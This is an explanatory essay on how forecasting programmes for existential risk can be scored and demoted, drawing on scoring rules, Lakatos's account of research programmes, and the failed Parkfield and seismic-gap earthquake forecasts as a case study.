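# When to demote a quantitative model of existential risk

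## What a forecasting programme on existential risk claims, and what demoting it means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers have tried to quantify all of them, estimating, for example, the yearly chance of nuclear war, the date by which AI will have transformed the economy, or the probability that humans die out this century. Some of these estimates are one person's guess, while others come from a forecasting programme, a continuing research effort that issues probabilities or dates from a model or a panel and revises them over time.

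Demoting a model means moving it to a lesser role. It is hard to know what should trigger this, because a team that forecasts extinction badly may never find out, whereas a weather service that forecasts badly finds out within days. The team therefore needs other grounds for deciding that its model no longer deserves the trust people place in it.

### Three kinds of programme

A structural model breaks a catastrophe into parts, puts a number on each part and computes the result. The simplest version multiplies probabilities along a chain. For example, to estimate the chance that laboratory work on enhanced influenza viruses starts a pandemic, researchers have multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that biosecurity then fails. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but researchers still have to estimate the inputs. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis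 and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, report that two published estimates from this same model differ by a factor of more than ten million. More elaborate structural models include fault trees, which work backwards from a failure through "and" and "or" branches, and Bayesian networks, which also let the causes depend on one another.

An expert panel uses experts' judgment instead of equations. The easiest way to run one is to survey the experts and take the median answer. The Delphi technique, which the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, takes more work. Experts answer, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary with everyone's reasons. Those with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone may then revise.

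An extrapolated trend assumes that a regularity in the record will continue. Researchers can sometimes estimate how often an event occurs by counting past cases, if there are many of them. To estimate the frequency of events larger than any on record, they have to assume how size and frequency are related and extrapolate from smaller, more common events. The estimate then depends heavily on the relationship they assume. Beard and colleagues cite the geophysicist Jeffrey Love, who compared his own estimate for a repeat of an extreme solar storm with another researcher's and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

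Real programmes mix the three. A panel may supply the parameters of a structural model, and a trend may supply its starting values.

People use the results for different purposes. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three. A government weighing the costs and benefits of a safety measure, or an insurer setting a premium, needs an accurate probability. A funder choosing between two risks may need to know only which is likelier. Groups that want to work together may need only a bound they can all accept, even an extreme one. Problems arise when people reuse an estimate made for one purpose for another. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, included a probability of human extinction to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits.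 That probability may be a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing extinction.

### How researchers have rated the methods

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel published an evaluation of methods for estimating extinction risk in 2013, and Beard and colleagues built on it. Several of the methods Tonn and Stiefel described are ways to discipline one person's judgement. In the "whole evidence Bayesian approach", the assessor splits the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimates each. In "evidential reasoning", the assessor states how far each piece of evidence bears on survival, and may leave part of the probability uncommitted. For example, human adaptability might support a 30% chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% chance of not surviving, with 60% assigned to neither. A formula then combines the pieces of evidence. In another method, the assessor imagines extinction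 scenarios until no new ones come to mind, then judges what share of all possible futures they make up.

Tonn and Stiefel wanted a panel of experts to see the results of all the methods before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues disagree because they think this would blend different perspectives and lose what each had to offer. Their objection is relevant to demotion, and it has force there, because a panel can check a model only if its members have not already anchored on the model's answer.

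Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria: how well the method uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it handles and reports what researchers do not know (uncertainty), how easily a small research group can apply it (accessibility), and how much the result helps with policy and communication (utility).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
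| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
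| Weighted expert opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar techniques | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

In these ratings, the methods that do well on quality do badly on accessibility, as the risk analyst Seth Baum points out in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his 2020 reply. The better methods are hard to use, which helps explain why researchers so often choose the others. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

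The ratings can help a team choose what to build. They are much less useful for deciding when to stop trusting what it has built, because they are informal judgements about how each method works, and there is no record of successful extinction forecasts to base them on.

### Why the catastrophe cannot score the forecast

The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, wrote that theories about the end of the world are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction by 2100, but it has to ask users to answer in good faith because it could never reward those who correctly predicted extinction.

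Years without a catastrophe provide some evidence for scoring a model, but very little. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid of a certain size with a true yearly chance of 0.004 of striking the Earth. The chance of seeing no strike in a hundred years is 0.996^100, or about 67%. A rival model that puts the yearly chance ten times too low, at 0.0004, gives a century without a strike a probability of about 96%. Such a century, even if perfectly observed, would therefore favour the wrong model by roughly 1.4 to 1.

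The record is even worse for extinction itself. Any catastrophe that would have prevented today's observers from existing is missing from their past, however likely it was, an effect researchers call the anthropic shadow. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they describe. If governments act because of a high estimate and no catastrophe follows, the estimate may have been too high, or it may have been right and prompted action that helped prevent the catastrophe.

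When probabilities are very small, the main problem becomes the chance of error in the analysis itself. In *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, Anders Sandberg recalls a paper he co-wrote on whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could cause a disaster. The chance that the analysis contained a mistake was larger than the risk he and his co-authors were trying to bound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is wrong, a computed risk of one in a billion offers little reassurance. Sandberg recommends bounding the risk with several independent arguments, though he admits this is a hassle.

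Teams therefore test proxies, which they can check and which seem related to what they cannot check. They score near-term forecasts from the same model or panel, check components such as the rate of laboratory infections, and compare the model with later data. If the team fixed and recorded the model before the outcomes occurred, this last comparison is a prospective test, the hardest kind to cheat on, even by accident.

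All of these proxies leave the last step, from disaster to extinction, untested, because there is no data on it. The components that teams can check tend to be the more mundane ones. Skill at short-range forecasting also may not carry over to long range. Beard and colleagues note that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in the Good Judgement Project, a large prediction study, did markedly worse on questions more than twelve months ahead. They also see no obvious way to tell how success in forecasting short-term AI milestones relates to success in forecasting the distant future. In the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists answered questions over both ranges.

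### Scoring a probability

A single day's weather cannot show whether a forecast of a 20% chance of rain was wrong. Over many days, we can check whether it rained on about 20% of the days given that forecast. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies in this way is calibrated. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. A forecaster who looks up how often it rains in a year and repeats that figure every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts will not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

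A scoring rule grades each probability against what happened, so it rewards a forecaster for giving higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. Under either rule, forecasters expect to score best by stating what they believe, so they have nothing to gain from exaggerating or hedging.

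Suppose one model gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 40%, and the event happens. The Brier scores are (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The log scores are about 2.30 and 0.92. Lower is better on both, so the 40% forecast wins. If the event had not happened, the 10% forecast would have won, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.16. A single question is therefore weak evidence about which model is better. If events of this type happen a quarter of the time, the two forecasts get the same Brier score on average.

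The choice of scoring rule matters more when probabilities are tiny, as they often are for existential risks. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8. The gap between the log scores reflects the fact that the second model gave the event a thousandth of the probability that the first did.

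That comparison uses likelihoods. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and the ratio of two likelihoods measures how far the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. In the example of the 10% and 40% forecasts, the ratio is 4 to 1. When a team sees the answer first and then works out what its model "would have" predicted, the likelihood depends on hindsight and is easy to skew.

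A score also needs a comparison, because a Brier score of 0.15 is excellent on hard questions and dreadful on easy ones. The usual comparison is a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". A complicated model's extra complexity is justified only if it scores better than the baseline.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Scores show that a model has missed. They do not show what to do about it, and here philosophers of science got there first.

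In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), Karl Popper says that scientists deduce predictions from a theory, preferring those that current theory contradicts, and compare them with experiment. The theory survives for the time being if the predictions come out true, and is falsified if they come out false. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, stresses in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) that many theories Popper thought unscientific, including astrology, do make claims that can turn out false, and that the fault lies in clinging to the theories after this happens.

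Probability forecasts do not fit this scheme neatly, as Popper knew. If a model gives an event a 10% probability and the event occurs, the model has not been contradicted. Somebody has to decide how improbable an outcome, or how bad a run of scores, counts as a failure, and that decision is most convincing when made before the outcome.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no hypothesis makes predictions without auxiliary assumptions about instruments, starting conditions and much else. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept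 the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

A team that rescues its model after a failed prediction may be right, as astronomers were when they proposed Neptune, or wrong, as they were when they proposed Vulcan. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offers the most useful way to tell the difference. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out, scientists work within research programmes. Each has a "hard core" of central claims, which they protect, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. Adjusting the belt is respectable, and Lakatos judges a programme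 by its sequence of adjustments. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) calls the sequence progressive if each new version predicts something new and unexpected and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. His stock example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrially advanced society and came up with an explanation after it happened in Russia instead.

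Suppose a team's model of laboratory accidents forecasts four infections for the next year, and twelve occur. The team could multiply its infection rate by a "reporting factor" of three. This revision is ad hoc because it makes the model fit without yielding any new prediction that could fail. Or the team could conjecture that inexperienced staff at new laboratories caused the excess, and forecast that most of the following year's infections will occur in laboratories less than two years old. Both revisions add a variable after the miss, but only the second makes a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

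Lakatos also held that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". Applied to forecasting, this rule would let a team keep any model until someone built a better one. Lakatos probably did not mean it so generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he seemed to think it reasonable to give up on Marxism even without a successful rival theory of where capitalism was heading. Forecasters also nearly always have a rival of sorts, because anyone can write down a baseline. A baseline that outscores a model usually explains much less, and its better score does not refute the model's core ideas. But the result does show that the model's numbers are not yet worth relying on, which is enough to justify giving the model a smaller role.

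### Four roles and two errors

A model can have one of four roles. As a basis for decisions, its output is used directly, as when a funder multiplies a probability by the expected damage to set a budget. As one input among several, its output is considered alongside a panel's median or a simple trend, and decision-makers don't rely on any single figure. As an exploratory tool, the model still helps researchers see which assumption affects the answer most, but they stop quoting the answer. In the archive, the team no longer updates the model but keeps its equations and dated forecasts where others can score them. Demotion moves a model one or more steps down this list, which is a convenience and not an established standard. A model can also move back up, just as Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover.

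A model demoted to an exploratory role is still useful. Baum observes that decision-makers often care less about a risk analysis's numbers than about what they can learn from its reasoning. He adds that the size of a risk matters only where it would change a decision. If a measure reduces the risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the probability.

Two errors are possible. A team can keep a bad model, and money and attention then follow a wrong number. Rowe and Beard warn that an erroneous or overconfident estimate may lead to a worse outcome than no estimate at all. A team can also drop a useful model. The decision it informed will not wait for a replacement, so somebody will make it on instinct, which is close to the method that Beard and colleagues rated very low for handling uncertainty. Or people will take the missing number for a missing risk. Rowe and Beard describe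 something similar with wide ranges, which policymakers tend to dismiss as ignorance when a high upper bound is itself a reason to pay attention. The same caution applies when a team finds that a risk is not estimable, meaning that the available evidence cannot narrow it to a range useful for the decision at hand. (Whether probabilities of extinction from AI belong in policy at all is partly a dispute about this.)

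A strict rule for demotion makes the first error rarer and the second more common. A lenient rule does the reverse. Four grounds for demotion look promising, and they can be put as claims for actual cases to test:

1. A model should stop being a basis for decisions if a simple baseline scores as well or better on the same questions.
2. Evidence should not count in a model's favour if the team decided how strongly the model predicted it only after seeing it.
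3. A model should lose standing when its team adds variables after misses and the additions yield no new prediction that could fail.
4. A model should not gain standing from questions whose resolution criteria, the written rules for settling what happened, are so loose that two careful scorers could reach different answers.

None of these is a safe reason to demote a model as it stands. A baseline forecast that nothing will happen outscores every honest forecast of a rare catastrophe until the catastrophe happens. Lakatos counted "postdiction", the explanation of facts already known, as a form of prediction, so old evidence need not be worthless. Adding a variable after a miss can also be right, as when astronomers proposed Neptune because Uranus had strayed from its predicted orbit. A badly worded question may be the fault of whoever wrote it, even when the model is good.

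## Earthquake prediction: forecasts that were tested and dropped

Earthquakes recur, unlike human extinction, so seismologists can record a forecast and compare it with what happens. Two of their best-known forecasts assumed that a large earthquake relieves the strain on a fault, that the strain takes years to build up again, and that a fault that has been quiet for a long time is therefore due for another large one. One forecast covered a short stretch of fault in California, and the other most of the Pacific Rim. Both failed, and the arguments that followed are relevant to all four of the proposed grounds for demotion.

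### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield is a hamlet in central California on the San Andreas fault, where the Pacific and North American plates slide past each other. The fault creeps steadily northwest of Parkfield, while to the southeast it stays locked and moves only in great earthquakes. The stretch in between, about 25 km long, had earthquakes of roughly magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years.

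In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh argued that these were "characteristic" earthquakes, meaning repeats of one event with the same location, size and manner of rupture. The evidence was best for the last two, in 1934 and 1966. They had the same epicentre and magnitude, both ruptured towards the southeast, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock. The evidence for 1881 and 1901 was little more than reports of shaking and cracked ground.

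To predict when the next Parkfield earthquake would come, Bakun and Lindh needed a model of recurrence. The simplest candidate was the time-predictable model, in which strain builds at a constant rate and the fault fails at a fixed stress, so the wait after an earthquake is proportional to how far the fault slipped in it. This did not fit Parkfield, where the fault seemed to have slipped about as far in 1922 as in 1934, but the next earthquake came 12 years after the 1922 one and 32 years after the 1934 one. Bakun and Lindh therefore adjusted the model so that every characteristic earthquake releases the same amount of stress and the fault normally fails at a fixed upper limit, but a foreshock can occasionally set off the main earthquake early. They took the 1934 earthquake to be an early one, and their model did not allow for late ones.

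They then numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a straight line to the dates, leaving out number 5, the 1934 earthquake:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number

The line puts earthquake number 7 in early 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years. The forecast of an earthquake before 1993 came from this estimate.

Bakun and Lindh left the 1934 earthquake out of their fit. A line through all six dates puts the seventh earthquake in 1983, two years before they published, and widens the 95% interval to about 17 years either side. They had a physical reason for the omission, but they found it after seeing which date did not fit. The close fit to the other five dates looked like evidence that Parkfield earthquakes are regular, but much of it came from leaving out 1934.

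Bakun and Lindh acknowledged the weakness only in an endnote, where they called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited" because the sample was so small. In the same note, they gave two lower probabilities of a characteristic earthquake by spring 1993. An earlier analysis of long-term probabilities had put the chance at 67%. If earthquakes occur at random with the same average interval (a Poisson process), the chance is 1 − exp(−8.2/21.9), or 31%. Officials and newspapers repeated the 95% figure rather than either of these.

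The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a US panel that reviews earthquake predictions, endorsed the method in 1984, according to a history of the experiment by the US Geological Survey (USGS), where Bakun and Lindh worked. Michael and Langbein (1993), in *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, write that the council approved the forecast itself in 1985 and had never approved an earthquake prediction before. A Californian council later approved the forecast too. Researchers filled the area with seismometers, borehole strainmeters, creepmeters across the fault and a laser that could detect a millimetre of movement over several kilometres. They hoped to catch warning signs in the days or hours before the earthquake.

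### The empty window

The earthquake had not happened by the end of 1992. In January 1993, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lessons of a Quake That Didn't Happen* that the experiment had cost about $20 million. In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake had triggered an official alert giving a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 within 72 hours, but no such earthquake followed. John Langbein, the geophysicist then in charge, told the paper that the assumptions behind the hypothesis were wrong and that the 95% probability had been optimistic. Steven Ward of the University of California, Santa Cruz, thought it should have been 32%. He pointed out that a series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more periodic than it is.

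How much the miss counted against the forecast depends on which of the endnote's figures we use. The probability of the predicted earthquake not occurring was 5% under the 95% forecast, 33% under the 67% forecast, and 69% under the random model. The miss was therefore about 14 times as likely under the random model as under the 95% forecast, but only about twice as likely as under the 67% forecast. The team that published 95% had good reason to stop using its model after one failed prediction, though a team that had published 67% could reasonably have carried on.

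Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, review several attempts to explain the delay. The best known involves a 1983 earthquake at nearby Coalinga, which changed the stress on the fault and may have delayed the Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years. Bakun and Lindh had written in 1985 that they did not know how Coalinga would affect the timing, so this explanation was not purely an afterthought, but a few years would not account for the whole delay. Another proposal was that the great San Andreas earthquakes of 1857 and 1906 had affected the intervals at Parkfield, which would explain the lengthening gaps after 1934. It does not explain the short gap between 1922 and 1934 unless other earthquakes in the surrounding region are included. Each repair created a need for another, a pattern Lakatos called degenerating.

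### The earthquake of 2004

A magnitude 6.0 earthquake finally struck Parkfield on 28 September 2004. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) reject the view that the forecast was right except for the date. They argue that the earthquake was late, that it differed in character from the one forecast, that it was also to be expected under a simple null hypothesis, and that the forecast was too vague to count as a prediction.

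The 2004 Parkfield earthquake came more than eleven years after the forecast window closed. It also differed in some ways from earlier earthquakes there. According to the California Integrated Seismic Network, the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes ruptured from northwest to southeast, while the 2004 one ruptured in the opposite direction and had no foreshocks. But Harris and Arrowsmith note that the rupture stayed within the expected section of the fault, and that the 1901 and 1922 earthquakes had no magnitude 5 foreshocks either. Bakun and Lindh therefore got the place and size about right, but the date, direction and foreshock wrong.

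The null hypothesis is the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. If Parkfield had characteristic earthquakes, its record should show more earthquakes of magnitude 6 than the law predicts. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, plot the earthquakes recorded in the Parkfield area from 1967 to 2005 and find no such surplus, with the magnitude 6 earthquake of 2004 falling within the law's 95% limits. They suspect that the regular series was an artefact of selection, since researchers had picked its earthquakes from several kinds of catalogue without clear rules.

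"Expectable" may be too strong, however. Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, used a null hypothesis based on the fault's deformation rate, which gave less than a 1% chance a year of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one in the 38 years after 1966 is about 32%, so the 2004 earthquake was unsurprising but less likely than not. Critics can choose a null hypothesis in hindsight too, which is a reason to write down the baseline along with the forecast.

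As for vagueness, Kagan and colleagues found many published descriptions of the expected earthquake that agreed only on the fault, the neighbourhood and a magnitude of about 6. Almost anything between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 km would have satisfied some of them. It may seem odd to complain that a forecast was untestable and also that it failed the test. But no significant earthquake of any description happened near Parkfield in the window, so the forecast failed on every reading. The loose wording would have mattered if, say, a magnitude 5.6 had come in 1991, because both sides could then have claimed it. (Forecasts of general AI run into the same difficulty.)

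The USGS scientists judged the experiment largely by its data. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) report in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that a large earthquake had, for the first time, struck in the middle of a dense network of instruments built to record it. Harris and Arrowsmith call it the best-recorded earthquake in the world up to then, and say the instruments were there only because people had been optimistic about predicting it. The data are a fair defence of the money spent, but they do not improve the forecast.

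The network's most useful result was that its water wells, strainmeters, and electric and magnetic sensors showed nothing statistically unusual before the earthquake. One earthquake cannot prove that precursors never occur, but it shows that a magnitude 6 can occur without any that good instruments detect. Bakun, who had co-written the 1985 forecast, and his colleagues concluded that reliable short-term prediction "still is not achievable" and that researchers should work instead on models of where and how strongly the ground will shake.

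The recurrence model remained in use in a weaker form. With the 2004 earthquake included, the six intervals range from 12 to 38 years and average nearly 25. *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield* fits five statistical distributions to these intervals and uses each to estimate the chance of the next earthquake, which is more modest than predicting a date. The paper also confirms that the 2004 earthquake made the series noticeably less regular.

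### Seismic gaps around the Pacific

Parkfield was a single case, and Kagan had pointed out that an experiment designed that way could not settle the underlying hypothesis for many decades. The seismic gap model applies the same reasoning to many places at once. In this model, the hazard on a section of plate boundary is low just after a large earthquake and rises with time, so the sections that have gone longest without one, called gaps, are the most dangerous.

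In 1979 William McCann, Stuart Nishenko and two colleagues published a map that divided the plate boundaries around the Pacific into 125 zones and coloured them by earthquake potential. Red meant the highest potential, orange the next highest and green the lowest. Three other categories covered zones with incomplete records, unusual plate motion or no history of great earthquakes.

Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested the map after ten years and more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above. They rejected the claim that hazard increases after a long quiet period. Earthquakes had been more common in recently active places than in the gaps.

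Nishenko and Lynn Sykes, another of the map's makers, replied in 1993. This account of their objections comes mainly from their critics. They disputed how Kagan and Jackson had read the map and which earthquakes they had counted, and said the forecast was for magnitude 7.5 and above. In *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003) answered that the 1979 paper had clearly said magnitude 7 or greater. They also reran the test with both thresholds on twenty years of data. The figures below are averages across three sets of magnitude measurements.

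| Zones | Number of zones | Magnitude 7+ earthquakes per zone | Zones hit by magnitude 7+ | Magnitude 7.5+ earthquakes per zone | Zones hit by magnitude 7.5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (highest potential) | 17 | 0.39 | 28% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Orange | 34 | 1.15 | 52% | 0.27 | 23% |
| Green (lowest potential) | 36 | 1.13 | 44% | 0.37 | 26% |

The null hypothesis was that all colours are equally hazardous. The gap model's map only ranked the zones, so Rong and colleagues had to supply numbers themselves. They assumed that a red zone was either one and a half times or twice as likely to have an earthquake as the others. At most 5 of the 17 red zones had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or above. If red zones were one and a half times as likely to be hit, the chance of so few is about 1 in 3,000, and if they were twice as likely, it is close to zero. At magnitude 7.5, the threshold the defenders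 chose, there are fewer earthquakes and the test is weaker, but the corresponding chances are still only 2% and 0.1%.

It is less certain that the gaps were safer than other zones. Rong and colleagues counted every earthquake of magnitude 7 or above and rejected, with 99.6% confidence, the hypothesis that the zones were equally hazardous, in the direction opposite to the gap model. But that calculation treats earthquakes as independent, and they argue that large earthquakes cluster, so the confidence is probably overstated. Counting only whether each zone had an earthquake largely avoids this problem, and the colours are then statistically indistinguishable. The safe conclusion is that the map's colours did not identify the dangerous zones.

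### Nishenko's probabilities

Nishenko published the final version of a much more exact forecast in 1991. For about 100 zones, he gave the characteristic magnitude and the probability of an earthquake of that size within 5, 10 and 20 years from January 1, 1989. The highest ten-year probability, 93%, was for a San Andreas zone with a characteristic magnitude of 6, evidently Parkfield.

*New Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (Kagan and Jackson, 1995) scored the first five years of Nishenko's forecast. Its null hypothesis assumed that future earthquakes would happen roughly where recent ones had. It was a Poisson process with rates taken from a smoothed map of earthquakes since 1977 and magnitudes following the Gutenberg–Richter law. Nishenko's probabilities implied 9.2 qualifying earthquakes, but only 2 occurred.

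Rong and colleagues repeated the exercise at ten years, using three tests. The first compares the number of zones hit with the number forecast. The second calculates the probability the forecast gave to the exact list of zones that were hit. The third subtracts the null hypothesis's log-likelihood from the forecast's. For each test, they simulated 100,000 records assuming the forecast was true and checked whether the real record resembled them.

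Nishenko's probabilities added up to an expected 17.5 zones with earthquakes, compared with 3.3 under the null hypothesis, and the observed number was 5. The gap forecast therefore failed the first test and the null hypothesis passed. In the direct comparison, the observed record was tens of thousands of times more probable under the null hypothesis than under the gap forecast using one earthquake catalogue, and millions of times more probable using the other. Fewer than 1% of the records simulated from Nishenko's probabilities scored as badly as the observed one.

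The gap forecast passed the middle test. When every probability is below one half, the most likely outcome is no earthquakes at all, so a forecast of too many earthquakes can still score acceptably on a decade with few. Kagan and Jackson had already warned against using that test without also checking the count. A team that chose its test after seeing the results could have reported that the forecast succeeded.

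Nishenko had not said clearly how far below a zone's characteristic magnitude an earthquake could fall and still count. The two catalogues also measure magnitude differently. Each has five qualifying earthquakes, but only two appear in both. An October 1994 earthquake off the Kuril Islands, in a zone with a threshold of 8.2, had magnitude 8.3 in one catalogue and 8.1 in the other. Rong and colleagues therefore also tried a threshold half a magnitude unit lower. The number of zones hit then rose to 12 or 13, close enough to 17.5 for the gap forecast to pass the test of numbers. It still lost the direct comparison with the null hypothesis, because too many of the earthquakes were in zones to which Nishenko had given low probabilities. The null hypothesis itself failed the middle test at the lower threshold. Trying both thresholds is a good way to handle loose criteria, because a verdict that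 holds under both does not depend on which one the tester chooses.

Kagan and Jackson had traced the excess to three assumptions. Nishenko made forecasts for some zones because they had had two or more large earthquakes, which biased the rates upwards. He calculated recurrence from the intervals between known earthquakes and left out the quiet time before the first and after the last. He also assumed that each zone releases all its slip in earthquakes of one size, when smaller and larger ones release much of it. None of this contradicts elastic rebound, the theory that earthquakes release accumulated strain, which Rong and colleagues explicitly accept. The steady motion of the plates determines the average slip over the long run, but not how regularly earthquakes come.

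One group at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran all three tests, and it had its own forecasting models to promote. This conflict of interest is less worrying because the result depends mostly on counting earthquakes in public catalogues, rather than on private data or delicate judgement.

### How far seismologists dropped the idea

According to Rong and colleagues, nobody had published a defence of the 1991 forecast by 2003. Yet at least 99 papers since 1995 had used "seismic gaps" in their abstracts or keywords, most without mentioning the failed tests. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) describes a 1999 debate in *Nature* in which many seismologists overlooked the results or blamed Nishenko's particular application of the seismic gap hypothesis. It adds that nobody has proposed a new testable version since the mid-1990s, so one could consider the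 hypothesis unsupported.

When a forecast fails, it is legitimate to blame the way the model was applied, as Duhem's argument about auxiliary assumptions implies, but anyone who does so should then supply a better application. Jackson and Kagan complain that official hazard calculations instead adopted modified characteristic models, in which fault segments interact and parameters are uncertain, and that the extra adjustable parameters make these models harder to falsify. The modified models may well be more realistic, since fault segments do interact and Parkfield gave good reason to admit more uncertainty. But without a forecast that could fail, nobody can tell whether the changes improved the model or only protected it from refutation.

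Keeping the old model also had practical drawbacks. Kagan and colleagues point out that it implies safety after a large earthquake, when the chance of another goes up. It also encourages people to treat segment boundaries as limits on an earthquake's size. The 2004 earthquake off Sumatra and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan both broke through several supposed boundaries. Still, Kagan and colleagues give Nishenko "enormous credit" for stating the model in a form that could be proved wrong, and they invite its supporters to try again.

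### What replaced the forecasts

Earthquake forecasting today is mostly probabilistic. A hazard model combines the rates of earthquakes of all sizes with estimates of how shaking weakens with distance. It gives the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given level within a given number of years. Engineers can use that to design buildings without knowing when the next earthquake will come.

For shorter periods, forecasters rely on the tendency of earthquakes to cluster. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) describes the standard model, ETAS, in which the earthquake rate is the sum of a constant background rate and a contribution from every past earthquake. Larger earthquakes contribute more, and each contribution fades with time. The rate therefore jumps after an earthquake, whereas in the gap model it falls.

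Zhuang and Sornette also precisely define how predictable earthquakes are. They measure a process's uncertainty by its entropy, the average log score of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has 0.562, so the second coin is more predictable by 0.131. For earthquakes, the equivalent of the fair coin is a Poisson process with the same average rate. If λ is the true rate at a given moment and m is its long-run average, the predictability per unit of time is the average value of λ ln(λ/m). This is zero if the rate never changes, and grows as earthquakes bunch together. No model can beat the Poisson baseline by more than this on average. A team that knew this limit could tell whether a model scored badly because it was poor or because earthquakes are hard to predict, but in practice researchers have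 to estimate the limit from models too.

The other change was in testing. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of test. In a retrospective test, modellers compare a model with past earthquakes they may already know about. In a pseudo-prospective test, they fit the model to data up to some date and score it on the years after. This is stricter, but according to the same paper, knowledge of those later years can still influence the modellers' choices. A prospective test avoids this problem by scoring the model on earthquakes that have not yet happened. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of testing centres, exists to run such tests. Kagan and colleagues report that by 2012 its centres in California, Japan, Switzerland and New Zealand were testing hundreds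 of models, none of which, as far as they knew, was a characteristic or seismic cycle model.

The clearest example of CSEP's approach is a Californian experiment that began on 1 January 2006. Modellers submitted 17 forecasts of where earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above would occur over the next five years. The organisers had specified the data source, processing and scoring in advance. During those five years, 31 such earthquakes occurred. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* reports that the best forecast was by Agnès Helmstetter and colleagues, who had smoothed the map of small earthquakes since 1981. Their method resembles the null hypothesis that had beaten Nishenko's forecast.

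Researchers then tried to improve on the smoothed map by multiplying several forecasts together. These hybrids did better than the map on past data, but in the prospective test reported in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake ...*, none was significantly more informative. The paper's explanation is that the fit used to combine the forecasts was unstable over time. The hybrids therefore did not replace the smoothed map.

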